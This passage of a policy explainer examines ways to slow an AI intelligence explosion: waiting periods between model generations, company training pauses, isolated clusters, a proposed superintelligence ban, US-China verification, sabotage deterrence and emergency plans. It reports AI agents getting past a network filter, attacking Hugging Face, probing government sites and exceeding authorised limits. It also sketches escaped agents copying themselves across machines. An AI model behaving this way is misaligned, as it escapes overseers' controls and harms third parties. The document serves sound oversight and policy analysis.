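The 14-day wait doesn't affect the nine doublings because even the last takes slightly longer than 14 days. The 90-day wait takes effect from the third doubling. The pace then stops rising, and software improves about 16-fold a year, compared with about sixfold at the start.

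A fixed minimum wait between AI generations would, in theory, prevent runaway progress. Ord proved that progress can become infinite by a fixed date only if infinitely many generations fit into a finite time, and any minimum wait rules that out. In practice, the wait would have to be long enough to slow the cycle of AI improving AI while people could still follow it.

The wait would not limit how much each generation improved. Effective compute now grows about tenfold a year, or 1.8-fold per generation at four generations a year. If each generation brought a 5.6-fold gain instead, a company would make three years' progress in one.

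Companies can also make large gains without training a new model from scratch, by giving an existing model more post-training or better tools, or by running more copies of it. If the law didn't count any of these changes as a new model, the loop could continue through upgrades to an old model.

Companies would have a reason to dispute what counted as "significantly" more capable. Ten updates that each improved a model by 10% would together make it 2.6 times as good, even if none looked significant on its own. To prevent this, the regulator could compare each update with the last model that had completed a wait, rather than the previous update. The law would have to cover partly trained models, since a company could use them before training officially ended. It would also have to cover rivals that used a newly released model for their own research.

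Some critics think the proposed waits are too short. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety non-profit CivAI, said that nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if an AI takeover were six generations away, the 14-day rule would delay it by 84 days, and the waits in Amodei's proposed law would delay it by 12 to 18 months.

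These delays are upper estimates, because Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that no progress happens during the waits. Staff and older models could actually keep preparing the next generation. But the calculation also leaves out what people might learn from studying each model. If they found a serious flaw, the agency could extend that wait.

### The companies' own pauses

Anthropic will wait 14 days before using any model that advances the frontier for research aimed at making future models more capable, though it can use the model for safety and security work in the meantime. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and says the wait may get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He argues that even a short delay prevents a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

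The exemption lets researchers use the strongest model to look for its own flaws, but could be a loophole. Training on human feedback began as safety research and made ChatGPT possible. A company could likewise use a new model to make its successor follow instructions better and end up with a more capable system. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work is exempt, and that Amodei didn't say anyone would check the 14 days. METR's staff at Anthropic might be able to do so if the company let them see which jobs had used the new model.

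Anthropic has also delayed the main training run (pretraining) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no safety or security incident prompted the delay. The company wants to better protect the model's weights (its learned numbers) from theft and better align the model with its developers' intentions. It is continuing smaller internal research. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, is moving more than 100 others, and says it has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

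A six-week delay could be a significant sacrifice because, according to Amodei, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Michael Parekh, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, 2026). But Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October stock-market filing. False statements in such filings carry legal risk, so the delay was probably real, though the filing doesn't show how much it slowed Anthropic's research.

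OpenAI's pauses this year followed incidents. After the Hugging Face attack, it took a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported in August. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, OpenAI wrote that it had also delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government sites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI also shelved the October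 release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These examples show that a frontier developer can stop major training work for weeks without going out of business. But OpenAI acted only after something had gone wrong, and both companies decided for themselves when it was safe to continue. Amodei's proposals would let the authorities stop a company from restarting a training run.

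### Isolated computers and paused workloads

A government could require companies to keep their most capable models on computers that have no internet connection and that only a few staff can use. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction by starting to require restricted clusters for its most sensitive training and model use, Mynavi News reports. Isolation would slow research mainly by making the model harder to use in everyday work. It would also help enforce a waiting period, because an inspector could check one cluster's records to see what the model had been doing.

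But isolation can fail. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated, and the agent in September's training run also got past a barrier. So a regulator would have to test the isolation regularly, for example by instructing a model to try to get out.

The next step up is the power to pause particular workloads in a data centre. The same building may run a company's research and also serve hospitals and banks, so officials would want to stop the research without interrupting the other services. Pausing a training run would do little lasting damage, because developers save copies of a model during training and can restart from the last one.

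Pausing training alone would not stop an intelligence explosion, because automated researchers could keep writing code and designing experiments on chips that run finished models. To stop that work too, officials would have to distinguish those chips from the ones serving customers, which would take the same records that auditors need.

The law would also have to define when officials could use this power. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, only the Commerce Department could have asked for a halt, and only from a federal judge in Washington. The department would have had to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. An intelligence explosion might not have met that test until very late, because rapid progress is not itself an imminent harm.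 Amodei's November principles would let authorities act earlier.

A blunter way to limit computing power is to stop companies from building data centres. In March, Sanders introduced a U.S. Senate bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), that would do this until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI's dangers. If the number of chips stopped growing and software kept improving threefold a year, a thousandfold rise in effective compute would take just over six years instead of three. But a software-driven explosion could run on existing chips, so the moratorium would prevent one only if research turned out to need more and more compute for experiments.

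### Banning superintelligence

The most severe proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September and unveiled the legislation on 23 September. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, list its main measures:

- Nobody may develop or deploy superintelligence.
- Companies must pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a process for reviewing models.
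- The agency monitors frontier models, and supervises the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.
- The United States seeks international agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

People who break the rules could spend up to 20 years in prison, a penalty similar to that for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which would force them to dissolve and permanently stop doing business, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

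The bill defines superintelligence more broadly than usual. Its definition covers AI that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and AI that could easily be modified to do so. A court might decide that some existing models already qualify. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

An intelligence explosion could begin with AI that is good only at AI research, so a ban on superintelligence would not by itself prevent one. The pause on advanced development would cover much of what the ban misses. Casar also said the bill would immediately halt AI's capacity "to develop new AI instead of humans", according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

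The sponsors argue that slowing down is not enough. Sanders compares AI companies to a driver racing towards a cliff, who should brake rather than just ease off the accelerator. His office said that companies had promised to pause if their technology became too dangerous, then took no meaningful steps to keep that promise. It said this before OpenAI's late-September pause and Anthropic's delay, but it could still object that the companies themselves decide when to stop and restart.

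Häggström makes a similar argument by imagining a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. If nobody can see the edge, driving more slowly only means reaching it later. This holds only if visibility doesn't improve. If researchers could use the extra time to learn which systems they can control, slowing down would reduce the risk as well as postpone it. Amodei believes they can, and promises that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Zvi sees no explanation of why Amodei believes it or how he would discover that he was wrong.

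Zvi also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant developer. The answer would show whether Amodei's main objection to a pause is that rivals abroad might continue, or whether he thinks the benefits of continuing outweigh the risks even without that competition.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". But the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

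### Ordinary research and the runaway case

Dean Ball, a policy writer who recently joined OpenAI, worries that fear of recursive self-improvement will lead governments to penalise ordinary uses of AI in research. In his personal newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he distinguishes two kinds of recursion. In weak recursion, a technology helps people make more and better versions of it, as when railways carried the materials for more railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own. As far as he knows, strong recursion has never happened.

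Ball accepts METR's findings as good evidence of weak recursion at Anthropic but sees almost no evidence of strong recursion. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and he suspects that people usually specified them. He also points out that companies have greatly increased the compute they use to run AI for research, which METR's check on training compute would not cover. If he is right, part of the acceleration came from spending on chips and might fade if that spending stopped growing.

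He would therefore ban handing control of AI development to AI, but still allow researchers to use AI as a tool. He also supports embedded evaluators, incident disclosure, strong security and audits. His warning applies most to broad rules. For example, a law against AI that helps build AI could cover the programs that companies have used for years to filter training data.

The distinction is less helpful for deciding when to slow down. An explosion may not require strong recursion. Ball writes that weak recursion could bring faster progress than ever within about a year, and could make AI much more dangerous. Weak recursion could also become strong gradually, as managers came to approve whatever their AI proposed.

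Amodei's waiting period avoids much of the problem because it restricts only significantly more capable models, and only temporarily, so researchers could keep using older AI for any purpose. Ball's concern still applies to safety research, which uses AI to monitor other systems and find security flaws. An exemption like Anthropic's would protect that work, though a regulator would need to check that exempt projects weren't disguised capabilities research.

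### Costs and unfair advantages

Each measure would delay some of AI's benefits. Ball expects advanced AI to help produce new medicines and materials, and a pause in training would delay the systems that might do this. A waiting period would have a smaller effect, because a company could release a safe model to hospitals and laboratories while it waited to use that model in its own AI research. Patients would still wait somewhat longer for the models that came after it. The permanent ban would delay benefits the most, since Congress would have to repeal it before anyone could build superintelligence, even if researchers had learned to do so safely.

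Newcomers would struggle most with the cost of government tests and a 90-day wait. Tech Trenches contrasts these companies with Anthropic, which raised $81 billion when it listed its shares. The government could reduce this problem by paying for the tests. A waiting period could even help newcomers if, like Anthropic's rule, it applied only to models that advanced the frontier, because it would delay the leader but not companies still catching up.

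Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He notes that the October draft is the only federal bill Anthropic has supported. That draft would have overridden some state AI laws, whereas Amodei now wants states to be free to pass stricter ones. Amodei has promised to make advocating for his five principles one of his top priorities, but Tech Trenches notes that he named no bill or sponsor for the speed limit. Bullock proposes writing a strong bill based on the essay and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports the bill.

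A government could also use these powers to favour one company. Suppose two developers finished equally capable models on the same day, and the agency made one wait 60 days and the other 180. The first would gain a four-month head start, which could be enough to make it the industry leader. The law could reduce this risk by requiring equal waits for models of the same measured ability and making the agency publish its reasons. Companies could also appeal to a court, but it would have to rule within weeks, because a decision after six months would come too late to undo the head start.

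## Could rival states restrain it together?

A speed limit on AI research applies only to companies in the country that passes it. If the United States made its developers wait 90 days between generations of AI models, Chinese developers could use the time to catch up, and China would run the same risk if it slowed first. Each government might therefore want everyone to slow down but refuse to do so alone.

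### Why a state might race anyway

Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to slow AI research or race. The table gives invented scores for how well one of them does under three beliefs about where racing leads. Higher is better, and the rival's scores are the same with the roles reversed.

| What happens | Racing brings a modest lead | The leader wins everything | Any race ends in loss of control |
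|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| It races, its rival slows | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| It slows, its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If racing brings only a modest lead, a state does best by slowing down as long as its rival does too, but slowing alone is dangerous. With these scores, a state should slow only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

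If the leader wins everything, a state scores higher by racing whatever its rival does. Both states therefore race and score 2, although each would have scored 4 if both had slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because even a state certain that its rival would slow down would gain by racing. If any race ends in loss of control, a state never scores more by racing than by slowing down, so neither has a reason to race.

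President Trump seems to hold the second belief. After meeting Xi Jinping in November, he told reporters, "Whoever wins SI wins," according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). His administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.

A leader can hold this belief and still fear losing control. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind a rival. To include this risk in the scores, suppose that racing alone scores 6 but carries a probability q of losing control, which scores 0. Racing still beats slowing down, which scores 4, as long as 6 × (1 − q) is more than 4, so the state would accept any risk below one in three. If it expected its rival to race regardless, it would accept any risk short of certainty, because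 losing the race also scores 0. By contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton set a limit of three in a million for the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

Verification, meaning checks on whether the other side is keeping an agreement, could make cheating less attractive. If inspectors caught a cheating state early, its rival would start racing too, and the cheating state would score 2 instead of 6. If the probability of catching it early is d, cheating is worth 6 × (1 − d) + 2 × d, which is less than the 4 for keeping the agreement once d is above one half. Imperfect checks could therefore be enough, but they would have to catch the cheating before the state's lead became decisive, which in an explosion might take only months.

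*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points to a precedent from late in the Cold War, when new ways of verifying missiles widened the options for arms control and helped make the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible.

### What inspectors would have to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two parts. Inspectors must confirm that a state has accurately described its declared AI work and that the resulting models have the required properties. They must also confirm that the state is doing no undeclared AI work, either in known data centres or on hidden chips.

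Inspectors could look for undeclared work in a known data centre partly by comparing its declared computing with its power use. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, which gives it 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Its operator declares that 45 million were used for customers, 15 million were used for training and 12 million were idle. Power readings suggest that only 2 million were idle. The unexplained 10 million chip-hours are equivalent to almost 14,000 chips running all month, enough for serious secret research. Inspectors could also repeat random parts of the declared training to see whether they got the same results, which would make it harder to disguise one job as another.

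Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks:

| Layer | What it could provide | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Records of what each chip did | Rivals may not trust the chip's supplier |
| Taps on the network between chips | Data to compare with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors such as power meters | An estimate of total chip use | Technical problems that nobody has solved |
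| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies in a cover story | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Evidence from spying and hacking | Other countries can't easily check it |

Several imperfect checks can together make a good one. If each check had a 30% chance of exposing a violation, and the checks were independent, two of them would catch it 51% of the time and all six 88%. In practice they would not be fully independent, since a government that frightened its engineers into silence would weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

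The three layers that rely on people and spies are the closest to being ready, because they need little or no new technology. Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites could also easily find undeclared data centres, while Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a less robust supplement.

Harack and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They expect new chip features to take the longest, partly because nobody can inspect the full structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. External devices, such as network taps, might take only several months of focused work. These wouldn't need the most advanced chips, so rival states could manufacture them together.

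States would also want to keep their models and code secret. Harack and colleagues suggest a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard. As a chip runs, the hardware produces a cryptographic commitment, a short string that identifies the data without revealing them. The state later sends the data to the neutral centre, where a program checks whether they match the commitment and follow the rules, and releases only the verdict. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that such tools could make AI governance credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies, but the neutral centre still needs a good deal of research.

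Five years may be too long, because Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher is 2027. An agreement made in time might have to rely on staff, spies and satellites to check compliance, and Harack and colleagues consider checks based on staff too unreliable to support an agreement on their own.

### Why software research is easier to hide

Baker and colleagues designed their checks for work that uses thousands of chips for months, such as a frontier training run, and deliberately excluded smaller projects. But a researcher might discover a better training method through small experiments. The method might fit in a few pages of text that someone could email abroad, so inspectors would find it harder to track than chips, which they can physically count.

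Better software also weakens limits on hardware. If software efficiency triples every year, a model that needs 9,000 chips today will need 1,000 in two years. A treaty that limited chips would have to keep lowering the limit, until inspectors were visiting universities and ordinary businesses. Harack and colleagues plan for this by assuming that algorithms may improve quickly and that developers can spread training across many small sites.

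Automated research would be easier to detect if it used millions of AI researchers, because they would need a large share of a company's chips. But inspectors, like a company's auditors, would need workload records to tell those chips from the ones serving customers.

How much research a state could hide depends on how much compute its experiments need. If the experiments must be nearly as large as the largest training runs, as in one of Whitfill and Wu's models, a secret programme would need huge clusters, which inspectors could look for. If small experiments are enough, an intelligence explosion is more likely and easier to conceal.

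### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Wang (now at Meta) doubt that a voluntary halt would work. Armed forces want the abilities that a halt would forbid, and without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

They propose deterrence instead, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tries to be the first to build superintelligence threatens its rivals, because it may lose control of the system or use it to dominate them. The rivals will therefore sabotage the project before it succeeds. If every state expects this, none will try. In the scores above, sabotage lowers the value of racing alone to less than 6.

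The sabotage could escalate in stages:

1. Spies read the developers' messages and watch their facilities.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly corrupt training data, or make chips fail more often.
3. Cyberattacks openly disable data centres or their power plants.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy them.
5. The conflict spreads to targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think a state would struggle to protect its data centres. Those above ground can't withstand hypersonic missiles, and building them underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. To limit the danger, they want states to make clear which actions would provoke which response, build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections so that rivals don't attack a data centre that only serves consumers. They expect the standoff to be temporary and hope the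 threat of sabotage will push states towards verification.

Deterrence would fail if rivals didn't notice the project, and a software-driven explosion could take place on chips a company already owned. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that one undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone is enough to spy on most companies. But Harack and colleagues doubt that spying could give a state reliable, continuing access to everything a rival's data centres compute. A government with partial information might miss an explosion or attack a harmless project.

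Even with good information, a government might not know when to act. METR's team had unusual access to Anthropic and still thought the company's progress might have sped up by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. A foreign intelligence agency would have to decide, with less information, whether such a figure justified an attack. Automation also advances gradually, so a developer could cross a red line in many steps, each seemingly too small to fight over.

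*Superintelligence Strategy* presents the threat of sabotage as stabilising, but *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that states might either avoid provocative projects or carry out their threats and go on to destroy data centres or chip supply chains. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival finishes its project, so a government that is unsure how much time remains has a reason to attack early. Covert sabotage is less likely to start a war because it can look like an ordinary training failure, but a rival that doesn't recognise it as sabotage may not be deterred.

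### A planned delay or open options

The AI Futures Project favours an agreement. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July on the project's detailed scenario, Plan A, in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project's *AI 2040* calls Plan A "the least bad plan we currently know of". The plan is a recommendation rather than a prediction, as Kokotajlo repeated on Rodriguez and Cox's podcast (2026).

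In November the group moved its own forecasts earlier, so governments may have less time than the scenario allows. A more severe slowdown would also increase what a state could gain by cheating. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would matter little if supervised projects were using millions, but it could be decisive if everyone else had dismantled theirs.

RAND, an American research institute, recommends that the United States not commit to one plan yet. Its "Freedom of Action" strategy, summarised in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), is to keep options open by spending money now on AI safety, monitoring of AI at home and abroad, technology for verifying agreements, modernised security agencies, and emergency plans.

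RAND compares seven more specific strategies. They range from American dominance, through joint development with China, to a verified global halt. If everything else failed, the United States would build scattered, self-sufficient settlements where some people could survive. The best choice depends on five questions that nobody can yet answer:

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI soon be too dangerous to justify its benefits? | Buy time and build defences | The case for acceleration is stronger |
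| Can humans and advanced AI coexist stably? | Building it is more attractive | Restrain or suppress it |
| Can states agree to hold back? | Cooperate | Only coercion can restrain AI |
| Could one state gain a decisive lead? | Acting alone may make sense | Nobody can dictate terms |
| Can a state suppress a rival's programme? | Deterrence is possible | Rivals can press ahead without fear |

Plan A depends on states being able to agree, and MAIM depends on them being able to suppress each other's programmes. Freedom of Action depends on neither, and the monitoring it would pay for is useful under almost any of the strategies. But some options will close unless someone prepares for them early. For example, the United States can't verify a treaty in 2028 unless someone has already built the equipment. Keeping options open also wouldn't reassure China, which would see the United States still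 racing. Clark, whose own company is in that race, thinks current US policy mostly accelerates AI, like spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Trump and Xi met at the White House days later and agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". They also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

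Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to share methods for testing advanced models before release and to prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, China, would advance the dialogue.

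Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Xi called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Coverage of the meeting mentions no separate session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the promised exchange took place or the leaders' own conversation counted as the exchange.

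The military agreement is weak. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appears in no written statement from the talks. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work. Harack and colleagues think verification would be hardest for weapons, even after five years of effort. The agreement also would not prevent an intelligence explosion, which could happen in a company's data centre even if soldiers kept control of every weapon.

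Both governments are still competing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in other countries. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent saw no conflict between this competition and the military agreement. Trump said he and Xi wanted moderate safety regulations, but not ones that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He also opposes "any form of globalist regulation". The two leaders expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

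The United Nations Security Council can impose binding measures on states, but the United States and China can each veto them. The Associated Press reported that Altman and Amodei briefed the council on the risks of AI on 23 September.

### Incident reports and war games

Rivals can take smaller steps without trusting each other much. Chan and colleagues recommend sharing information about incidents and agreeing on which early signs of an explosion to report. If a swarm of American AI agents, like the one that attacked Hugging Face, broke into a Chinese power company, China's leaders might think the US government had ordered the attack. A quick warning, with technical details that Chinese engineers could check, might prevent retaliation.

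The new channel could provide such a warning, but only after the company involved understood its own accident. According to OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack, the company took about a week after the attack ended to find that its own agents were probably responsible. A government may also hesitate to admit an accident that reveals a weakness, and its rival may suspect the admission is a cover story.

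Chan and colleagues also want governments to run war games that simulate an intelligence explosion. One team might learn that a company in its country had tripled its rate of progress, while the other had only satellite photographs and a rumour. The organisers could then introduce a failed training run and see whether either team mistook it for sabotage, how long each took to decide, and whether anyone used the incident channel. The games would be poor forecasts, because players take risks that real leaders might not. But officials could learn that they had no legal power to pause a data centre, or didn't know whom to call in Beijing, while there was still time to fix the problem.

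## How could society prepare for the effects?

Even if governments notice an intelligence explosion early and slow it down, they may gain only months. Building a vaccine factory, passing a law or training judges to use AI can take years. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, software progress becomes ten times as fast within 17 months, so a country that started preparing when the acceleration began might not finish until most of it was over.

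### What can wait for better AI

If AI compressed a century of technological change into a decade, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, people would still learn, argue and hold elections at today's pace. It would be like living from 1925 to 2025 while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Such a decade would raise problems well beyond weapons and runaway AI. Governments would have to decide who may claim resources in space and what legal protection to give AI systems that might be conscious. Voters would have to judge claims from AI that argues better than any person. A regime whose AI police and officials never became disloyal might stay in power indefinitely.

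MacAskill and Moorhouse think that some of these problems, but not all, can be left to superintelligence. The argument for leaving all of them is that an aligned superintelligence could solve them, while a misaligned one would make them irrelevant. Under MacAskill and Moorhouse's test, a problem can wait if AI will be able to help before the problem becomes urgent and if no useful option will disappear in the meantime. Otherwise, people should start working on it now.

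The search for new drugs can mostly wait. If AI soon finds drug candidates far faster than chemists do, extra searching by hand today will help only the patients who need treatment before then. It makes more sense to start on factories and clinical-trial networks now, because they take years to build however capable the AI is.

Preventing a power grab can't wait until superintelligence exists. Someone could seize control of a country with much less advanced AI and would then control the superintelligence that came later, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. The chance to agree on limits may also disappear. Neither the United States nor China now knows which would win an AI race, and each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. They could therefore agree to share before either wins, but the winner would have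 much less reason to do so afterward.

The test depends on guessing the order in which abilities arrive, which forecasters have often got wrong. It also shows which problems are urgent, but not which solutions would work. Some of the main proposals for the urgent problems could be ready much sooner than others. The times below are rough estimates.

| Measure | Who would act | Time needed | Main cost or risk |
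|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency plans | Emergency agencies, AI companies, data-centre operators | Months, or longer if they need new laws | Abuse of emergency powers |
| Cyber defences | Hospitals, banks, power companies | Months to years | Replacing old equipment |
| Medical countermeasures | Health ministries, manufacturers | Months for masks, years for factories | Expired stock and idle factories |
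| Income support after mass job loss | Legislatures, benefit agencies | A year or more | Large payments when tax revenue is falling |
| AI tools for legislatures, courts and civil society | Those bodies and whoever funds them | Months to buy, longer to learn | Dependence on suppliers |
| AI that obeys the law | Developers, government buyers, legislatures | Years, because the research is unfinished | Refusal of lawful orders by mistake |

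### Plans for four emergencies

California, New York and the European Union require companies to report AI incidents, but The Future Society's *AI Security Policy* points out that no US federal plan covers what happens after a system crosses a dangerous threshold. Chan and colleagues want governments to keep emergency plans ready for several kinds of extreme AI progress.

A plan for a **cyber attack** would list the services that must keep running and explain how they would run without their usual computers. A hospital might need paper records, backups that attackers can't reach, and permission to install an urgent repair without weeks of checks. Existing cyber plans are a good start but may not include everyone needed. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* argues that a government using its ordinary cyber arrangements would be poorly prepared, and that it should involve AI companies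 and data-centre operators.

In an **epidemic**, making and distributing a vaccine is likely to be the slowest step. In the earlier invented example, this took 60 days, during which infections rose to about 400,000. If standby factories cut that to 30 days, infections would reach only 6,400. A health ministry would have to pay to keep those factories ready even in years without an epidemic. It could also stockpile masks and other protective equipment, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest installing far-UVC lamps, which kill airborne germs, in indoor spaces. Masks and lamps would work even against an unidentified virus.

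To respond to **mass job loss**, governments would need money more than fast decision-making. A legislature could decide in advance that if office employment fell by, say, 5% in six months, unemployment benefits would automatically rise and last longer. An ordinary recession might trigger the increase by mistake, but people who lost their jobs in a recession would need the money too. It would be harder to pay for the benefits. If AI replaces much human work, more income will go to the owners of capital and land, and a government that relies on taxing wages will lose revenue just when it has to spend more.

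**Loss of control** has had the least attention. Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that researchers have written much about preventing it but very little about what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control. He divides the task into containing and neutralising the system, and making infrastructure and institutions robust enough to limit the damage. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) calls for comprehensive emergency protocols because a failure in an advanced model could spread across essential services.

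### A plan for escaped AI agents

Suppose a group of AI agents escapes from a developer's computers and starts copying itself onto others. An emergency plan might look like this, though all the numbers are invented.

| Part of the plan | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Alert | Any escape from a developer's computers brings the response team together, but gives it no new powers |
| Trigger | The agents are active in two or more essential services, or the developer can't stop them within six hours |
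| Decision-maker | A named minister, or a named deputy, decides within three hours and tells the legislature and a court the same day |
| First actions | The developer stops the model and saves its records. Data-centre operators isolate the affected machines. Cloud companies look for copies and cancel stolen passwords. Officials warn other governments |
| End of powers | Powers lapse after seven days unless a court extends them, and after 30 days unless the legislature votes to continue |

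OpenAI took about a week to trace the July attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, so a trigger that relied on the developer's report would have come far too late. The plan therefore also has to accept reports from victims. An attack like this one, which did little damage and was not aimed at an essential service, should set off the alert but not the emergency powers.

The alert stage also matters because a loss of control would probably not happen overnight, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026). If each escape were slightly worse than the last, officials waiting for one dramatic event might never act. A rule such as "three alerts in a month count as a trigger" would help, but it would also give companies a reason to describe escapes as something else.

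Governments would need other countries' help with some of the first actions, because copies of an escaped AI could be running on foreign machines. Chatham House recommends drafting "off-the-shelf" agreements before a crisis, so that governments don't have to negotiate from scratch. Such an agreement could commit each side to search its own data centres when the other sent proof of an escape.

### AI for those who check the government

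If only presidents and ministries had advanced AI, they could produce laws, orders and legal arguments much faster than anyone could examine them. Suppose an agency used AI to issue 5,000 pages of rules a week, and a legislative committee had ten staff who could each read 200 pages a week, or 2,000 in total. With a capable AI system, the staff could search all 5,000 pages for unlawful provisions and read the suspicious ones themselves.

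Chan and colleagues suggest buying AI tools that strengthen the checks between branches of government. They also want citizens and civil society to get timely access to AI that can help them detect, document and contest unlawful uses of AI. A charity might use it to find that a benefits system was wrongly rejecting disabled applicants, then prepare their appeals. Without early access, the charity might be using models a generation older than the benefits agency's.

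The rules for buying and using software also delay governments' adoption of AI. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote that British and American civil servants working on sensitive matters could not easily use the most powerful models available to the public. They propose revising those rules, agreeing confidentiality terms with developers and training staff early. Officials would also need AI that points out their mistakes, because flattering answers could help a minister make a bad decision faster and more confidently.

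### What should AI do with an unlawful order?

Government AI could also commit abuses itself. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that AI agents in high-stakes jobs should serve the people they work for only within the law. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would be bad for their boss.

They give the example of a prison warden who wants to punish a disrespectful prisoner. The warden forges a doctor's note that stops the prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. Under US law the prisoner could sue a human warden, and the state would probably pay the damages. The prisoner could not sue an AI warden, because it is not legally a "person". The medical staff would not be liable either, because they were deceived, and in some states the government is immune. The prisoner there would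 have nobody to hold responsible, so the best protection is an AI that won't forge the note.

O'Keefe and colleagues think programmers no longer need to translate laws into code to build law-abiding machines, because language models can read statutes and court decisions, keep up with changes in the law, and consult lawyers in hard cases. Earlier proposals usually assumed that programmers would encode a few laws by hand.

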